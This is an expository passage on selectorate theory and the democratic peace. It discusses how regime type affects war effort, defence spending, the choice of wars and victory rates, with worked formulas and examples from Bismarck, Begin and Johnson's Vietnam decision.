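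Arena and Nicoletti (2014) argue in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision* that selectorate theory's core assumptions do not by themselves imply that leaders of more inclusive regimes will rely on public goods to stay in office. They say this conclusion requires a few peculiar modelling choices that the assumptions don't justify. The objection also applies to the theory's argument about war effort, which treats victory as a public good. If large-coalition leaders had no general preference for public goods, there would be less reason to expect them to spend more on winning.

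### Whose money pays for the war

The prediction also holds only if leaders fund the war effort with money that would otherwise have gone to their supporters. A dictator may be able to borrow, get weapons from an ally, or conscript people outside his coalition, which takes nothing from his supporters.

He may have savings too. The junta's leader in the earlier budget example had $667 to spare, which he could put into a war without losing any supporters. Whether he would do so depends on how much he values the money compared with winning, and a dictator who expects exile or prison after a defeat has a strong reason to spend it. The 2025 formula leaves no such reserve, because in it every leader spends her whole budget on staying in office.

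Total wars are the hardest cases for selectorate theory. Joseph Stalin needed few supporters, but the Soviet Union mobilized against the German invasion of 1941 about as completely as any country ever has. The theory can explain this because members of Stalin's coalition would have lost their posts and probably their lives if Germany had won, so victory was worth far more to them than their share of whatever he might have saved by spending less on the war. In the one-party state of the first table, supporters would want the million spent on the war if each would lose privileges worth more than 990 in a defeat. The theory therefore predicts that the gap in war effort between democracies and autocracies is widest in wars that the losing regime could survive.

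In the 2025 model, a leader who isn't in a dispute spends nothing on effort, because there is no outcome for it to improve. The model leaves out weapons that a government buys in peacetime to deter an attack or prepare for one, so a democracy could spend little on defence for years and still fit the theory. *Defense effort and institutional theories of democratic peace and victory* reports that democracies have lighter defence burdens than other states in peacetime and make a greater effort in war.

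### Whether supporters can judge the result

Winning gains a leader support only if her supporters know she has won before they decide whether to keep her. In the 2025 model, they see the outcome of the dispute before making that choice. But in a real war, an election may come halfway through, or the fighting may end in a truce that both governments call a victory.

Leaders have less reason to fight hard when their supporters are poorly informed. If supporters give their leader credit for only half the value of a victory, v falls from 10 to 5, and the switch to war effort comes at 200,000 supporters instead of 100,000. If the benefits arrive after the next election, a leader who cares only about keeping her job may get no credit for them. She would do better to spend the money on something voters will notice sooner.

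This difficulty could be worse for large-coalition leaders. Ten senior officers can read the casualty reports and visit the front, while ten million voters depend on what journalists find out and what the government publishes, and each voter has little reason to study the subject closely. A free press and an opposition party help narrow this gap in information, but their strength doesn't necessarily match the size of the winning coalition.

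## Measured effort in war and in peacetime

No government publishes how many resources its leader moves from other uses into winning a war, so researchers rely on reported military spending and troop numbers. Some of their disagreement over whether democracies try harder comes from how they use these figures.

### What the usual measures count

Most studies measure effort with one of two ratios. The material defence burden is military spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The human defence burden is the share of the population in military service. Dividing by income or population keeps a large, rich country from looking more committed just because it has more money or people.

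Either ratio can measure the level of effort during a war or the change in effort after the war begins. The level and the change can lead to opposite conclusions, as these invented figures show.

| | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime burden | 2% of GDP | 5% of GDP |
| Wartime burden | 6% of GDP | 7% of GDP |
| Rise, in percentage points | 4 | 2 |
| Wartime burden as a multiple of peacetime burden | 3.0 | 1.4 |

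The autocracy tries harder if effort is measured by wartime burden. But the democracy has shifted twice as much of its income into the war, which is closer to what the theory predicts. Measuring the change in spending also has a weakness, because it understates the effort of a country that prepared early. The autocracy may have needed less extra spending because its army was ready.

The burden can also rise without any new effort if GDP falls. In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's military spending rose from about 3 percent of GDP to about a third, partly because its GDP shrank by more than a quarter. The figure excludes weapons donated by foreign governments. Russia spent about 4 percent of its GDP on its military that year. The gap between the two countries probably has more to do with which of them faced conquest than with how their leaders hold office.

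Secrecy and deliberate distortion add further error to the standard international data, as Orsun (2020) acknowledges in *Dimensions of Democracy and Military Expenditure*. Budgets also don't show what the money is for. A dictator who doubles his officers' pay to keep them loyal is handing out private goods, but the increase looks like military effort. Counting soldiers avoids that problem but treats a conscript with a rifle as equal to a fighter pilot.

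### The selectorate theorists' own test

In 2004 the four selectorate theorists tested five new hypotheses, using data on up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993. This was a harder test than explaining the eight known regularities. They found that leaders with large coalitions were choosier about their fights. They also found that democratic leaders tried harder than autocrats to win wars that did not end quickly, and demobilized much more slowly after a war ended.

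The condition in the first result fits the theory, because a democracy that has chosen an easy opponent may win before it needs to mobilize. A long war is more likely to be one that its leader misjudged or that someone else started.

The hypothesis generalized an observation that the political scientist Bruce Russett made about the United States in 1969. Slow demobilization fits the earlier point that a defeated government may go back on its promises about policy, but it could also have a simpler explanation. In the table above, the democracy has four points of GDP to cut after the war and the autocracy has two. If each cuts one point a year, the democracy takes twice as long to return to normal, even if its leader has no interest in enforcing the peace.

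The theorists repeated their analyses with country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself at other times and so remove lasting differences such as geography. The results did not materially change. They also allowed for an exception to their account of autocrats, who may start trying harder if they discover during a war that their hold on office is weaker than they thought. They expected this to be rare because defeated autocrats lose office less often than defeated democratic leaders. The exception looks more important, though, because autocrats who lose office tend to fare much worse than democratic leaders who do.

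A paper by Keisuke Nakao, included in National Affairs' research digest *Martial arts*, begins from the observation that democracies appear less likely to win as a war goes on. This is compatible with the finding that they try harder in long wars. A leader who mobilizes because the war is going badly will show both high effort and poor odds.

The War Prevention Initiative describes a war game that paired fictitious democracies and autocracies in conflicts of varying difficulty and let each leader choose between diplomacy and war. Democratic leaders were more reluctant to enter difficult wars, but those who entered outspent the autocrats and won more often. Differences in national wealth or geography are a less likely explanation for this result than for a similar pattern in historical data. However, the players did not have to give up real public services, such as schools, to pay for their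 armies.

### Competition for office or a large coalition?

Other researchers have found that democracies make a greater effort in war, but they have not found that coalition size is the reason. In *Defense effort and institutional theories of democratic peace and victory* (2007), Benjamin Goldsmith found that democracies had lighter material and human defense burdens than non-democracies in peacetime, but made a greater effort in war.

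Goldsmith then separated three features that usually occur together in democracies. Political competition, meaning how openly rivals can contest office, tended to account for the results. Constraints on the executive were also associated with greater effort in war. But Goldsmith found little evidence that wide participation or a large winning coalition (W) had the predicted effects.

Party competition could plausibly produce both low defence effort in peacetime and high effort in war. An opposition party can attack a government for wasting money on weapons when there is no apparent threat, then attack it for underfunding the army once a war has begun. On Goldsmith's reading, democracies are distinctive because their defence effort is flexible.

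His result is a problem for selectorate theory but doesn't refute it. Countries with open competition usually have large coalitions too, so the data contain few cases that could separate the effects of the two. The same overlap can also make the theory look stronger than it is. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), a critique of the theorists' statistics, argues that W's apparent effect comes partly from its correlation with democracy.

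Dan Reiter and Allan Stam had earlier found no significant relationship between regime type and either burden. According to *Butter Versus Guns?* (Biles 2013), a student conference paper on this literature, Goldsmith suggested that data quality might explain the disagreement. Goldsmith's study covered 1886 to 1997, and he tried several estimates of GDP for the years before reliable figures exist. Reiter and Stam had used three industrial statistics in place of GDP. This might explain the different results on spending, but Biles points out that it can't explain those on soldiers, because calculating the share of a population in uniform doesn't require GDP.

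### Who votes and who can be challenged

Orsun also objects that Goldsmith's study used regional indicators instead of country fixed effects, so a lasting difference between two neighbours, such as France and Switzerland, could be mistaken for an effect of their institutions. Orsun's analysis covers 159 countries from 1950 to 2000 and includes country fixed effects. It splits democracy into inclusiveness, the share of adults with the right to vote, and contestation, the extent to which the government tolerates opposition.

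Leaving out the other variables, his equation for inclusiveness has the form

log M = a + bI + cF + dIF,

where M is military spending as a share of GDP, I is inclusiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, and F is 1 if the country is fighting an interstate war and 0 if it isn't. Inclusiveness changes the peacetime burden by b and the wartime burden by b + d. The term d therefore measures how much more an inclusive regime's burden rises when war comes. Contestation enters the equation in the same way.

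Orsun estimates b + d at 0.31, which means that the most inclusive regimes had a wartime burden 37.6 percent higher than the least inclusive. Inclusiveness had no robust effect on the burden across war and peace together. Since most countries are at peace in most years, this suggests that the difference appears mainly in wartime.

Contestation worked in the opposite direction. Regimes that tolerated the least opposition had a wartime burden 29.9 percent higher than those that tolerated the most. Orsun's explanation is that a leader whom nobody can safely challenge doesn't have to spend his whole budget on keeping supporters, so he can use the surplus to fight hard and earn a reputation that deters later opponents.

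His main example is Otto von Bismarck, who became Prussia's prime minister in 1862 after parliament refused to fund army reform. Bismarck spent the money anyway. He governed without an approved budget for four years, during which he fought Denmark and Austria. Parliament then legalized the spending by 230 votes to 75. In France, by contrast, the legislature resisted Napoleon III's army reform, and Prussia defeated him in 1870. Bismarck's freedom resembles that of the junta leader with money to spare in the earlier budget example.

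Combining Orsun's two estimates gives a predicted wartime burden for each type of regime. The next table lists these burdens, with the lowest set to 100, using his examples.

| Regime | Example | Relative wartime burden |
|---|---|---|
| Few can vote, opposition tolerated | United States in the 19th century | 100 |
| Few can vote, opposition suppressed | Saudi Arabia | 130 |
| Most can vote, opposition tolerated | Sweden | 138 |
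| Most can vote, opposition suppressed | Belarus | 179 |

A full democracy comes out only about 6 percent above a closed autocracy, and modest errors in either estimate could reverse that gap. This may be why earlier studies disagreed. Orsun notes that Jeff Carter and Glenn Palmer found lower war spending in democracies when they used a single index of democracy. He argues that such an index hides two opposite effects.

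Orsun's result for inclusiveness matches selectorate theory poorly, although he presents it as agreeing. Voting rights determine the size of the selectorate (S), not of the winning coalition (W). The theory predicts a weak war effort from a one-party state with universal suffrage, but in Orsun's results such regimes make the greatest effort.

### A larger economy to draw on

Before selectorate theory, David Lake's *Powerful Pacifists* (1992) gave a different reason for democracies to be formidable in war. It treats the state as a supplier of services that can overcharge its citizens, which economists call rent seeking. Citizens can control a democratic state relatively easily, so it overcharges them less. Rent seeking also gives a state a reason to expand, so on this account autocracies are more warlike because they do more of it.

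Biles summarizes two ways in which the behavior Lake describes makes a state stronger militarily. A state that takes less for itself distorts the economy less, so the country becomes richer. Its people are also more likely to regard its policies as legitimate and to contribute their wealth to support them. Only the second effect would raise the usual measure of effort. If a democracy has an economy of 1,200, an autocracy has one of 1,000, and each spends 10 percent on a war, their burdens are identical but the democracy has 20 percent more to fight with.

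Lake supported his argument with the results of wars between democracies and autocracies since 1816. The democratic side won about four times as often as the autocratic side. On an eleven-point scale of democracy, the winners averaged about three points more than the losers. These figures only record who won, so they cannot show whether the winners tried harder, had larger economies or picked weaker enemies. Michael Desch, a critic of the idea of a democratic advantage, also objected that non-democracies supplied most of the troops in some of the winning alliances. He questioned whether democracy makes countries rich, since countries may become democratic because they are rich.

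### What gives way when war comes

The selectorate formula for effort also implies that if leaders with large coalitions move a larger share of a fixed budget into the fighting, non-military spending should fall further during a war in democracies than in other states.

Carter and Palmer (2016), in *How the Piper is Paid*, found the reverse. Dictatorships cut non-military spending more than democracies did during interstate wars. Democracies in recent decades did not make up the difference by raising taxes or printing money, which governments of both kinds largely avoided. The study also found little support for the argument that democracies rely more on debt.

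This finding rests on a different view of what supporters want. Orsun describes an earlier model by the same two researchers in which the general public values social spending more than a ruling elite does. A dictator can cut schools and pensions deeply because his supporters care little about them, but a democratic leader who did so would anger the people she depends on. Schools and victory are both public goods, and voters may not want to give up one for the other.

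The theory can be partly defended on the grounds that many private goods, such as rigged contracts and permission to take bribes, never appear in a budget. A dictator who cuts hospitals to buy shells may have taken nothing from his own coalition. His effort would then look large in the accounts but take little from his supporters. In that case, though, the theory also loses its reason to expect him to hold back.

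### The political price of mobilizing

If voters dislike the cuts that a war requires, mobilization should endanger the leader who orders it. Carter (2017), in *The Political Cost of War Mobilization in Democracies and Dictatorships*, starts from research finding that fighting or losing a war does no more political damage to democratic leaders than to dictators. He argues that researchers should have studied mobilization instead. Wars raise military spending and often lower social spending. This shift should hurt democratic leaders more, because the public has more weight in their coalitions, while the armed forces and civilian elite have more weight in dictators' coalitions.

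Carter found support for this argument in the period from 1950 to 2001. The argument fits badly with the simplest version of the selectorate model, in which a large coalition prefers the war effort to the money. But victory in a war over something remote may not be worth what supporters give up for it, and a leader who enters such a war may have to choose between losing it and paying for it at the voters' expense.

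Biles makes a similar point about how much a war matters to voters. In 1999 the United States intervened in Kosovo, far from home, under a president who was barred from running again. In 1939 France went to war with Germany, a neighbour it had fought in two major wars in the previous seventy years. A democracy may look half-hearted in wars like Kosovo and fully committed in wars like France's, and averages over all wars mix the two.

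Carter also expects democracies and dictatorships to differ most in their conflict behaviour when a war would require heavy mobilization. A democratic leader who foresees that need has a reason to stay out of the war even if she expects to win.

### Spending money to save lives

Effort can also be measured in casualties, and by this measure democracies seem to exert less. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2010) analysed a new dataset of deaths in interstate wars from 1900 to 2005 in *Bear Any Burden?* and found that highly democratic states suffered significantly fewer deaths. They argue that leaders who are more accountable to their citizens face strong pressure to reduce the loss of life in war.

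A government can make a large effort and still have low losses if it buys more artillery, armour and aircraft, which can often achieve what another government achieves with infantry. In selectorate theory, a large-coalition leader has a reason to substitute equipment for soldiers, since the soldiers and their families may be among the voters she needs. A democracy that does this will seem to be trying harder when effort is measured by spending and less hard when it is measured by losses, which is another reason to look at both.

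Biles doubts that democracies try harder at all, because their leaders are under pressure to avoid casualties. He argues that electoral competition pushes leaders towards narrower war aims and strategies that risk fewer lives, both of which can lower the defence burden. Goldsmith's results suggest that democracies do try harder in wartime, though he too gives competition the central role. Biles could be right about a limited air campaign and Goldsmith about a war for national survival.

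### Democracies at peace

Democracies appear to increase military spending more than other states when war comes, usually from a lower starting level. None of this evidence suggests that their spending is permanently higher. In *Bearing the Defense Burden, 1886-1989*, an earlier study by Goldsmith, democracies spent proportionately less on defence than other states after allowing for economic and other political differences.

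Fordham and Walker (2005), in *Kantian Liberalism, Regime Type, and Military Resource Allocation*, also tested whether democracies spend less on their militaries. They did so because liberal thinkers had hoped that low military spending might prevent arms races and would leave more money for domestic programmes. Von Hagen-Jamar (2017), in *Preparing for War*, reports that they too found that democracies spent less. He also cites work by William Nordhaus, John Oneal and Bruce Russett in which democracy reduced spending indirectly, by making conflict with some other states less likely.

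Some democracies, including the United States and Israel, are conspicuous exceptions to this average. *Democracy, external threat, and military spending* (2021) treats them as part of a larger pattern. Among countries that see no significant external threat to their interests, democracies devote considerably less to the military than non-democracies do, but they do not spend less among countries that see such a threat.

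Von Hagen-Jamar explains why threats should affect military spending more in a democracy than in an autocracy. National security is an unusual public good because a country without enemies has it without paying for it. A leader who depends on public goods to stay in office therefore does better to fund schools or cut taxes until a threat appears, and then move money into defence. An autocrat's military budget may serve another purpose, such as buying the loyalty of officers, which the autocrat needs just as much when the neighbours are friendly.

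His evidence comes from the long nineteenth century, roughly 1789 to 1914. He found that democracies' military spending rose and fell with the danger they faced, while autocracies' responded less. Threatened democracies spent more relative to autocracies, whereas the 2021 study found only that they do not spend less. Few states of that period combined competitive elections with mass suffrage, so much of the result probably depends on a handful of countries. Still, the result extends the idea of a jump to the years before any fighting starts. A democracy may arm quickly in peacetime once its leaders and voters believe that a rival is dangerous, and may let its forces shrink when that belief fades.

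## Which fights leaders choose to start

The resources a leader would commit to a war matter only if she enters one, and she can often stay out. Selectorate theory predicts that leaders with many supporters will turn down wars that leaders with few supporters would accept. Counting victories is not enough to test this prediction, because victories can come from fighting harder as well as from choosing wars more carefully.

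### How defeat raises the entry threshold

The entry threshold worked out earlier was for a leader who cares only about keeping her job. A fuller version includes what the war itself brings her. Suppose that winning gives her a prize worth B, that fighting costs her c whoever wins, and that holding office is worth F. If she loses the war, there is a chance d that her supporters remove her. Staying out is free, and a victorious leader always keeps her job. If her chance of winning is p, going to war is worth

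pB + F − (1 − p)dF − c,

while staying out is worth F. She therefore enters when

p > (dF + c) / (B + dF).

This formula is an illustration and simpler than the theorists' own models. If B is 1, F is 4 and c is 0.2, a leader who has a 10 percent chance of removal after defeat will enter when her chance of winning is above 43 percent. If her chance of removal is 60 percent, she will enter only when her chance of winning is above 76 percent. In selectorate theory, democratic leaders face the higher risk of removal, but the records of what happened to defeated leaders leave it uncertain whether that risk, d, differs so much between regimes.

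The other terms can matter as much as d. A dictator who has only a 10 percent chance of removal but values office at 12, because losing it means prison, has a threshold of 0.64. A larger prize lowers the threshold. If B rises from 1 to 4, the threshold of the leader with the 60 percent risk falls from 0.76 to 0.41, which makes her slightly more willing to fight than the first leader was over the smaller prize.

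Leaders with a higher threshold win a larger share of their wars because they choose easier fights, which is a selection effect. Suppose two leaders have thresholds of 0.43 and 0.76 and face the same opportunities for war, with chances of winning spread evenly between 0 and 1. The bolder leader enters 57 percent of these wars and wins 71 percent of those she enters. The more cautious leader enters 24 percent and wins 88 percent, although both fight equally well.

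Tangerås (2008) reaches the same conclusion with a formal model in *Democracy, autocracy and the likelihood of international conflict*. In the model, voters can credibly threaten to punish a leader for a bad outcome, but an autocrat's selectorate cannot. Fear of removal therefore makes democratic leaders more selective about the wars they start, and on average they win those wars more often.

### Why a secure leader can afford the risk

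The chance of removal after defeat also depends on how secure the leader was beforehand. Valenzuela Correa and Smith build this into their model, in which a leader's standing with her supporters depends on the policies she provides and on a random shock, which represents everything else that affects her popularity. If her standing falls too low, they replace her. A dispute adds a second random shock, because it may go very well or very badly.

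Let m be the distance between her expected standing and the level at which supporters would remove her. The ordinary shock has variance σ², and the dispute adds variance γ². Her chance of surviving in office is then

Φ(m/σ) without a dispute, and Φ(m/√(σ² + γ²)) with one,

where Φ gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a given number of standard deviations. The second expression assumes that the dispute leaves her expected standing unchanged, so that only the risk differs. The table shows three leaders for whom a dispute doubles the variance.

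| Leader's position before the dispute | Survival without a dispute | Survival with a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation safe | 84% | 76% |
| Three standard deviations safe | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| One standard deviation short | 16% | 24% |

The dispute lowers the first leader's chance of survival by eight percentage points and the second's by less than two. In the model, a leader starts a dispute when her private reward from it exceeds the value of office multiplied by the drop in her chance of survival. If office is worth 4, the first leader needs a private reward of at least 0.32, but the second needs only 0.06. A very secure leader can therefore start a dispute over something she cares about only slightly.

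Autocrats reach this level of security more easily, because the loyalty that grows with time in office comes from private goods, which matter less in a large coalition. The next table shows how much entering a dispute would reduce each leader's chance of survival in the earlier war-effort example, where one leader's coalition is 5 percent of the selectorate and the other's is half. It assumes that both leaders are one standard deviation safe when they take office, and that the ordinary shock has a standard deviation of 0.6 in the model's units. These values are invented, and the table is an extension of the model.

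| Rounds in office | Survival lost, W = 0.05 | Survival lost, W = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 points | 8.1 points |
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Very many | 1.4 | 8.2 |

The leader with the large coalition has almost the same reason for caution throughout her time in office. The autocrat starts out equally cautious, and a little extra security doesn't change that at first. A dispute reduces a leader's chance of staying in office most when the leader is about 1.2 standard deviations away from losing it, since a less secure leader may lose office anyway and a more secure one can survive a bad result. The autocrat becomes free to start disputes for his own reasons only once he is well past that point.

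### Gambling for resurrection

The third leader in the survival table gains from the dispute because she will probably lose office if nothing changes, and a wider spread of outcomes gives her a better chance of staying. A disaster does her little extra harm, since she would probably have lost office anyway. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. With office worth 4, she would start the dispute even if, apart from its effect on her survival, it left her worse off by as much as 0.32.

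The desire to stay in office usually makes democratic leaders cautious, but it can also lead them to start a fight. Valenzuela Correa and Smith give the example of Menachem Begin, who ordered an airstrike on an Iraqi nuclear facility in June 1981, three weeks before an Israeli election. The strike succeeded, and his Likud party finished about 10,000 votes ahead of its nearest rival. The margin was small enough that the strike could have decided the election, but nobody can say how Begin would have done without it. He also had other reasons to want the reactor destroyed.

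An approaching election makes a leader easier to remove, but the model gives no clear prediction about whether it makes such gambles more likely overall. A leader who is behind has more reason to take a risk, while one who is comfortably ahead has more reason to wait. Valenzuela Correa and Smith studied 37,350 leader-months from 105 democracies between 1945 and 2014 and found no robust effect of a coming election on involvement in disputes.

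That result doesn't show whether leaders gamble, since the two responses could cancel out. A proper test would need a monthly measure of each leader's risk of losing office. Earlier researchers had used unemployment and inflation as a substitute, but monthly unemployment figures don't exist for enough countries and years. The paper does not test the model's prediction that leaders facing removal are particularly likely to start disputes.

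### Do large-coalition leaders wait for better odds?

The selectorate theorists tested the entry threshold more directly in 2004, using the same data as their work on war effort. They asked whether the odds of victory affected a leader's willingness to fight, and whether that effect depended on the size of the winning coalition (W). Large-coalition leaders were more reluctant than small-coalition leaders to fight wars without overwhelming odds of victory. They were also more selective about disputes short of war, but less so than about wars.

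The difference between wars and lesser disputes gives the theory some support, because a failed dispute usually does less damage and is less likely to end a leader's career. If c falls to 0.05 and d to 0.2 in the earlier formula, the threshold drops from 0.76 to 0.47. A general dislike of violence among democratic leaders could explain part of this pattern, but it would less easily explain why the odds of winning matter in nonviolent disputes.

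Small-coalition leaders showed no selectivity in wars or lesser disputes, whether the theorists measured the odds of winning on a continuous scale or only by whether they passed a set level. This result is stronger than the theory requires. Even a leader with a 10 percent chance of removal should avoid a war he is nearly certain to lose, because he would suffer its losses and gain nothing. Perhaps autocrats' private aims vary so much that the odds explain little of what they do. Autocrats may also misjudge the odds, or know something about them that researchers' estimates leave out.

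Valenzuela Correa and Smith's main test concerns tenure and covers 156,514 leader-months in 178 states between 1840 and 2014. For each month a leader was in office, they recorded whether the country entered a militarized dispute and whether it started the dispute or was the target. They counted a state as a large-coalition system if it scored above 7 on the Polity scale of democracy, which runs from −10 to 10. The test therefore compares democracies with other states and does not measure W directly.

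New democratic and non-democratic leaders started disputes at similar rates, but the rates diverged as leaders stayed in office. The paper's coefficients imply that after ten years, a non-democratic leader's odds of starting a violent dispute in a given month were about 1.7 times what they had been on his first day, while a democratic leader's were a little under 0.6 times.

The model predicts the rise for autocrats but a roughly constant rate for democrats. Valenzuela Correa and Smith suggest that democratic leaders start fewer disputes over time because they deal first with the issues they care about most. The decline is less certain than the rise, because only the rise remained statistically significant when the two researchers added fixed effects for country and year.

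By the same coefficients, an autocrat's odds of starting a violent dispute peak after about eleven years, and after twenty they are only about 30 percent higher than when he took office. The political scientist Daehee Bak had argued that autocrats are most prone to conflict in the middle of their rule, after they have consolidated power but before it begins to decline. The learning model cannot explain why the odds fall after the peak, because in it an autocrat's supporters only become more loyal.

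The evidence on which leaders get attacked was weaker. The model implies that long-serving autocrats should be attacked more often because they put less effort into disputes, but the data showed no clear difference from democracies. Leaders have more control over their choice of targets than over who attacks them.

The 2025 results support the claim that security in office makes leaders bolder. They do not show that democratic leaders choose easier opponents, because the test measures the strength of the leader's own country but not her chance of winning. The 2004 results and the long debate over how often democracies win are more relevant to that part of the prediction.

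### Victory rates for attackers and targets

The best-known figures come from Dan Reiter and Allan Stam's book *Democracies at War* (2002). They separate states that started wars from those that were targets, and leave out wars that ended in a draw.

| | Democracies | Mixed regimes | Dictatorships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars won by states that started them | 14 of 15 (93%) | 21 of 36 (58%) | 21 of 35 (60%) |
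| Wars won by targets | 12 of 19 (63%) | 18 of 45 (40%) | 16 of 47 (34%) |

Democracies won nearly all the wars they started, as we would expect from the entry threshold. But their win rate was also higher than that of dictatorships when they were attacked, by 29 percentage points, compared with 33 points among states that started wars. Choosing easy opponents is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the advantage should then be much smaller when the other side starts the war. Some selection may remain even among targets, because a democracy facing a much stronger enemy can make concessions before the fighting begins. Greater effort, more wealth or better allies could also help a democracy that is attacked.

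*A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (Reiter 2010) gives two reasons why democracies succeed in the wars they start. The first, which selectorate theory also gives, is that their leaders fear losing office. The second is that their leaders have better information. A free press and open debate expose bad plans, and officers can give unwelcome advice without risking punishment. Elected leaders also fear coups less, so they can promote officers for ability instead of loyalty.

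Better information would raise the rate of victory even if every leader had the same threshold. Suppose a dictator won't fight unless his chance of winning is at least 0.76, but his officers exaggerate it by 20 points, so he enters wars when the real chance is as low as 0.56. With opportunities spread evenly as before, he wins 78 percent of his wars instead of 88 percent. A researcher who saw only those results might conclude that he feared defeat less.

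Reiter acknowledges that this advantage depends on debate that sometimes doesn't happen. Governments may plan a war in secret to surprise the enemy, which improves the plan's chances but excludes many people who might have found its faults. He also notes that the 2003 invasion of Iraq rested on flawed evidence about weapons of mass destruction, and that open debate had not sufficiently exposed the flaws.

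### Are the victories really about democracy?

Critics of these figures first question how researchers select and count wars. *Democracy and Victory* (Desch 2002) checks two versions of the claim against current data. Of 31 wars involving democracies since 1815, three ended in draws, and the democracies won 23 of the other 28. In a broader set of 51 wars between more and less democratic states, the more democratic side won 36, or 71 percent.

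Desch accepted that these are strong correlations but argued that many of the cases are poor tests. Some combine several wars into one. In the standard data, the Second World War is a single victory for the democracies, yet in spring 1940 Germany decisively beat Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, even though together they had slightly more soldiers and people and a larger steel industry. The democracies later won in Europe in alliance with the Soviet Union, which contributed so much that Desch would not count the result as evidence that democracy helps states win wars.

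He also excluded wars in which one side had more than twice the other's strength on at least two of three measures of power, unless democracy had caused the imbalance. This is reasonable for testing whether democracies fight better, but poor for testing whether they choose their wars better. A leader with a high threshold will look for opponents she can easily overpower, so the exclusion removes much of the evidence that the selection argument predicts.

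Desch prefers to explain victory by power, together with factors such as nationalism and how much each side cares about the outcome. He cites a study by Ivan Arreguín-Toft in which the stronger side won nearly 71 percent of wars between states from 1800 to 1998, about the same as the success rate of the more democratic side in Desch's own count. Power explains why a side wins once the war has begun, but selection may still explain why a democracy was fighting a weaker state in the first place.

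Israel is important to this dispute because it is a small democracy that has won several wars. In a 2008 book, Desch argued that Israel attacked Egypt in 1967 because it feared destruction, not because it was optimistic about winning. Reiter replies that the army was very confident and had passed this confidence on to the politicians by the time the cabinet voted 12 to 2 for war. Fear and confidence could both have played a part. A leader who thinks waiting is dangerous will accept lower odds of winning, but Israel's leaders seem to have had good odds anyway.

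Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon gives clearer evidence that domestic support mattered. In May, the Israeli cabinet approved a limited invasion by 11 votes to 7, but Begin thought the majority too small and held back. After gunmen badly wounded Israel's ambassador in London in June, the cabinet voted 14 to 2 for war, and he went ahead. This is stronger evidence that he was protecting himself politically before a war than of how he judged the odds, which had changed little in a month.

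Whether Israel won in Lebanon depends on the definition of victory. Reiter and Stam counted the war as a win because Israel seized territory and drove the Palestine Liberation Organization out of Beirut. Desch counted it as a draw because the longer-term results were poor. Reiter replies that judging wars by their longer-term results would also take victories away from autocracies, including Germany's conquests in the Second World War and Iraq's capture of Kuwait in 1990. Democracies might therefore still have the better record if that standard were applied to every war, but there are so few wars that a handful of judgements can change the size of their advantage.

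### What happens when draws count

Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, put draws back into the analysis and found that democracies were not significantly more likely to win, whether they started the war or were its targets. He also separated states that start wars from those that join later, when they can see how the fighting is going. Joining the winning side near the end is a safe choice, but it does not show the foresight needed to start a war well.

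Leaving out draws especially overstates the success of states that start wars, because a government that attacks and gets a stalemate has usually failed to get what it wanted. If democracies had also started five wars that ended in draws, a hypothetical number, their rate of victory would fall from 93 percent (14 of 15) to 70 percent (14 of 20). For a target, a draw may mean that the country survived, so counting it as a failure would be unfair. It may therefore be best to count draws differently for attackers and targets.

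Downes's statistical result shows that the finding of a democratic advantage depends on a choice about which reasonable researchers disagree. It does not establish that democracies have no advantage, because democracies have started very few wars and a difference can lose statistical significance when the sample is small. Reiter and Stam answered Downes in *Another Skirmish in the Battle over Democracies and War* (Reiter, Stam and Downes, 2009), and Reiter returned to Downes's main historical case, the Vietnam War, the following year.

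Selection may also help explain why democracies do worse in long wars. Suppose a government starts 80 easy wars, each with a 95 percent chance of victory, and 20 that it has misjudged, each with a 40 percent chance. If 90 percent of the easy wars but only 10 percent of the misjudged ones end within a year, the government will win about 94 percent of its short wars and 57 percent of its long ones, even though its army did not get worse at fighting. *Democratic victory and war duration* (2025) considers selection and two other possible reasons for this pattern.

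### Johnson's choice in Vietnam

In February 1965, Viet Cong forces attacked American troops at Pleiku in South Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson responded with airstrikes on North Vietnam, which grew into a major bombing campaign, and the United States eventually sent more than 500,000 troops. Downes found that top officials knew at the time that escalation would probably lead to a long and costly stalemate. If Downes is right, a democratic leader chose a war he did not expect to win.

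Domestic politics also pushed Johnson towards fighting, contrary to the theory. He believed that pulling out would cause a political backlash and destroy the Great Society, his programme of social legislation. His landslide win in 1964 had left him secure in office, so this was not gambling for resurrection in the usual sense.

The entry formula can include this fear. If s is the chance of losing office by staying out, the leader enters when

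p > (dF + c − sF) / (B + dF).

With d at 0.6 and the other original values, a 40 percent chance of losing office by staying out lowers the threshold from 0.76 to 0.29. A leader who would suffer badly from defeat may still accept poor odds if backing down is also dangerous for her. Johnson's immediate fear was for his programme more than his job, but the same calculation applies to a leader who values the programme as part of holding office.

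Reiter replies first that the case may not belong in the argument, because it is debatable whether the United States or North Vietnam started the war. He then cites opinion polls from 1965. In March, 85 percent of Americans wanted either to hold the line in South Vietnam or to invade the North, and 15 percent wanted to withdraw. In June, 79 percent agreed that the Communists would take over the rest of Southeast Asia if the United States did not stand firm.

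The public did not expect an easy victory either. In an August 1965 poll, only 14 percent predicted an American victory. In December, 7 percent expected a clear-cut victory and 69 percent expected a compromise. Reiter concludes that voters and officials made similar estimates and supported the war because they thought the stakes were high. But most of these polls came after the escalation had begun, so they may partly reflect support for a president already at war. Reiter also concedes that Johnson's account of the Gulf of Tonkin incident in 1964 may have led the public to exaggerate the threat.

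High stakes are a fair explanation, and the entry formula allows for them through B. But Reiter also treats Johnson's domestic worries as support for selection effects theory, since the theory assumes that elected leaders think about their political future. This defends the theory's assumption but gives up much of its prediction. A leader who worries about voters will be cautious if they would punish a defeat more than a refusal to fight, but she can end up entering a war with poor odds if they would punish the refusal at least as much.

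The war eventually damaged Johnson. Casualties reduced public support, and in 1968 he decided not to run for re-election. He seems to have been right that failure would be politically dangerous. His decision to go to war is therefore harder to reconcile with a theory in which that danger keeps leaders out of unpromising wars.

### Allies and insurgents

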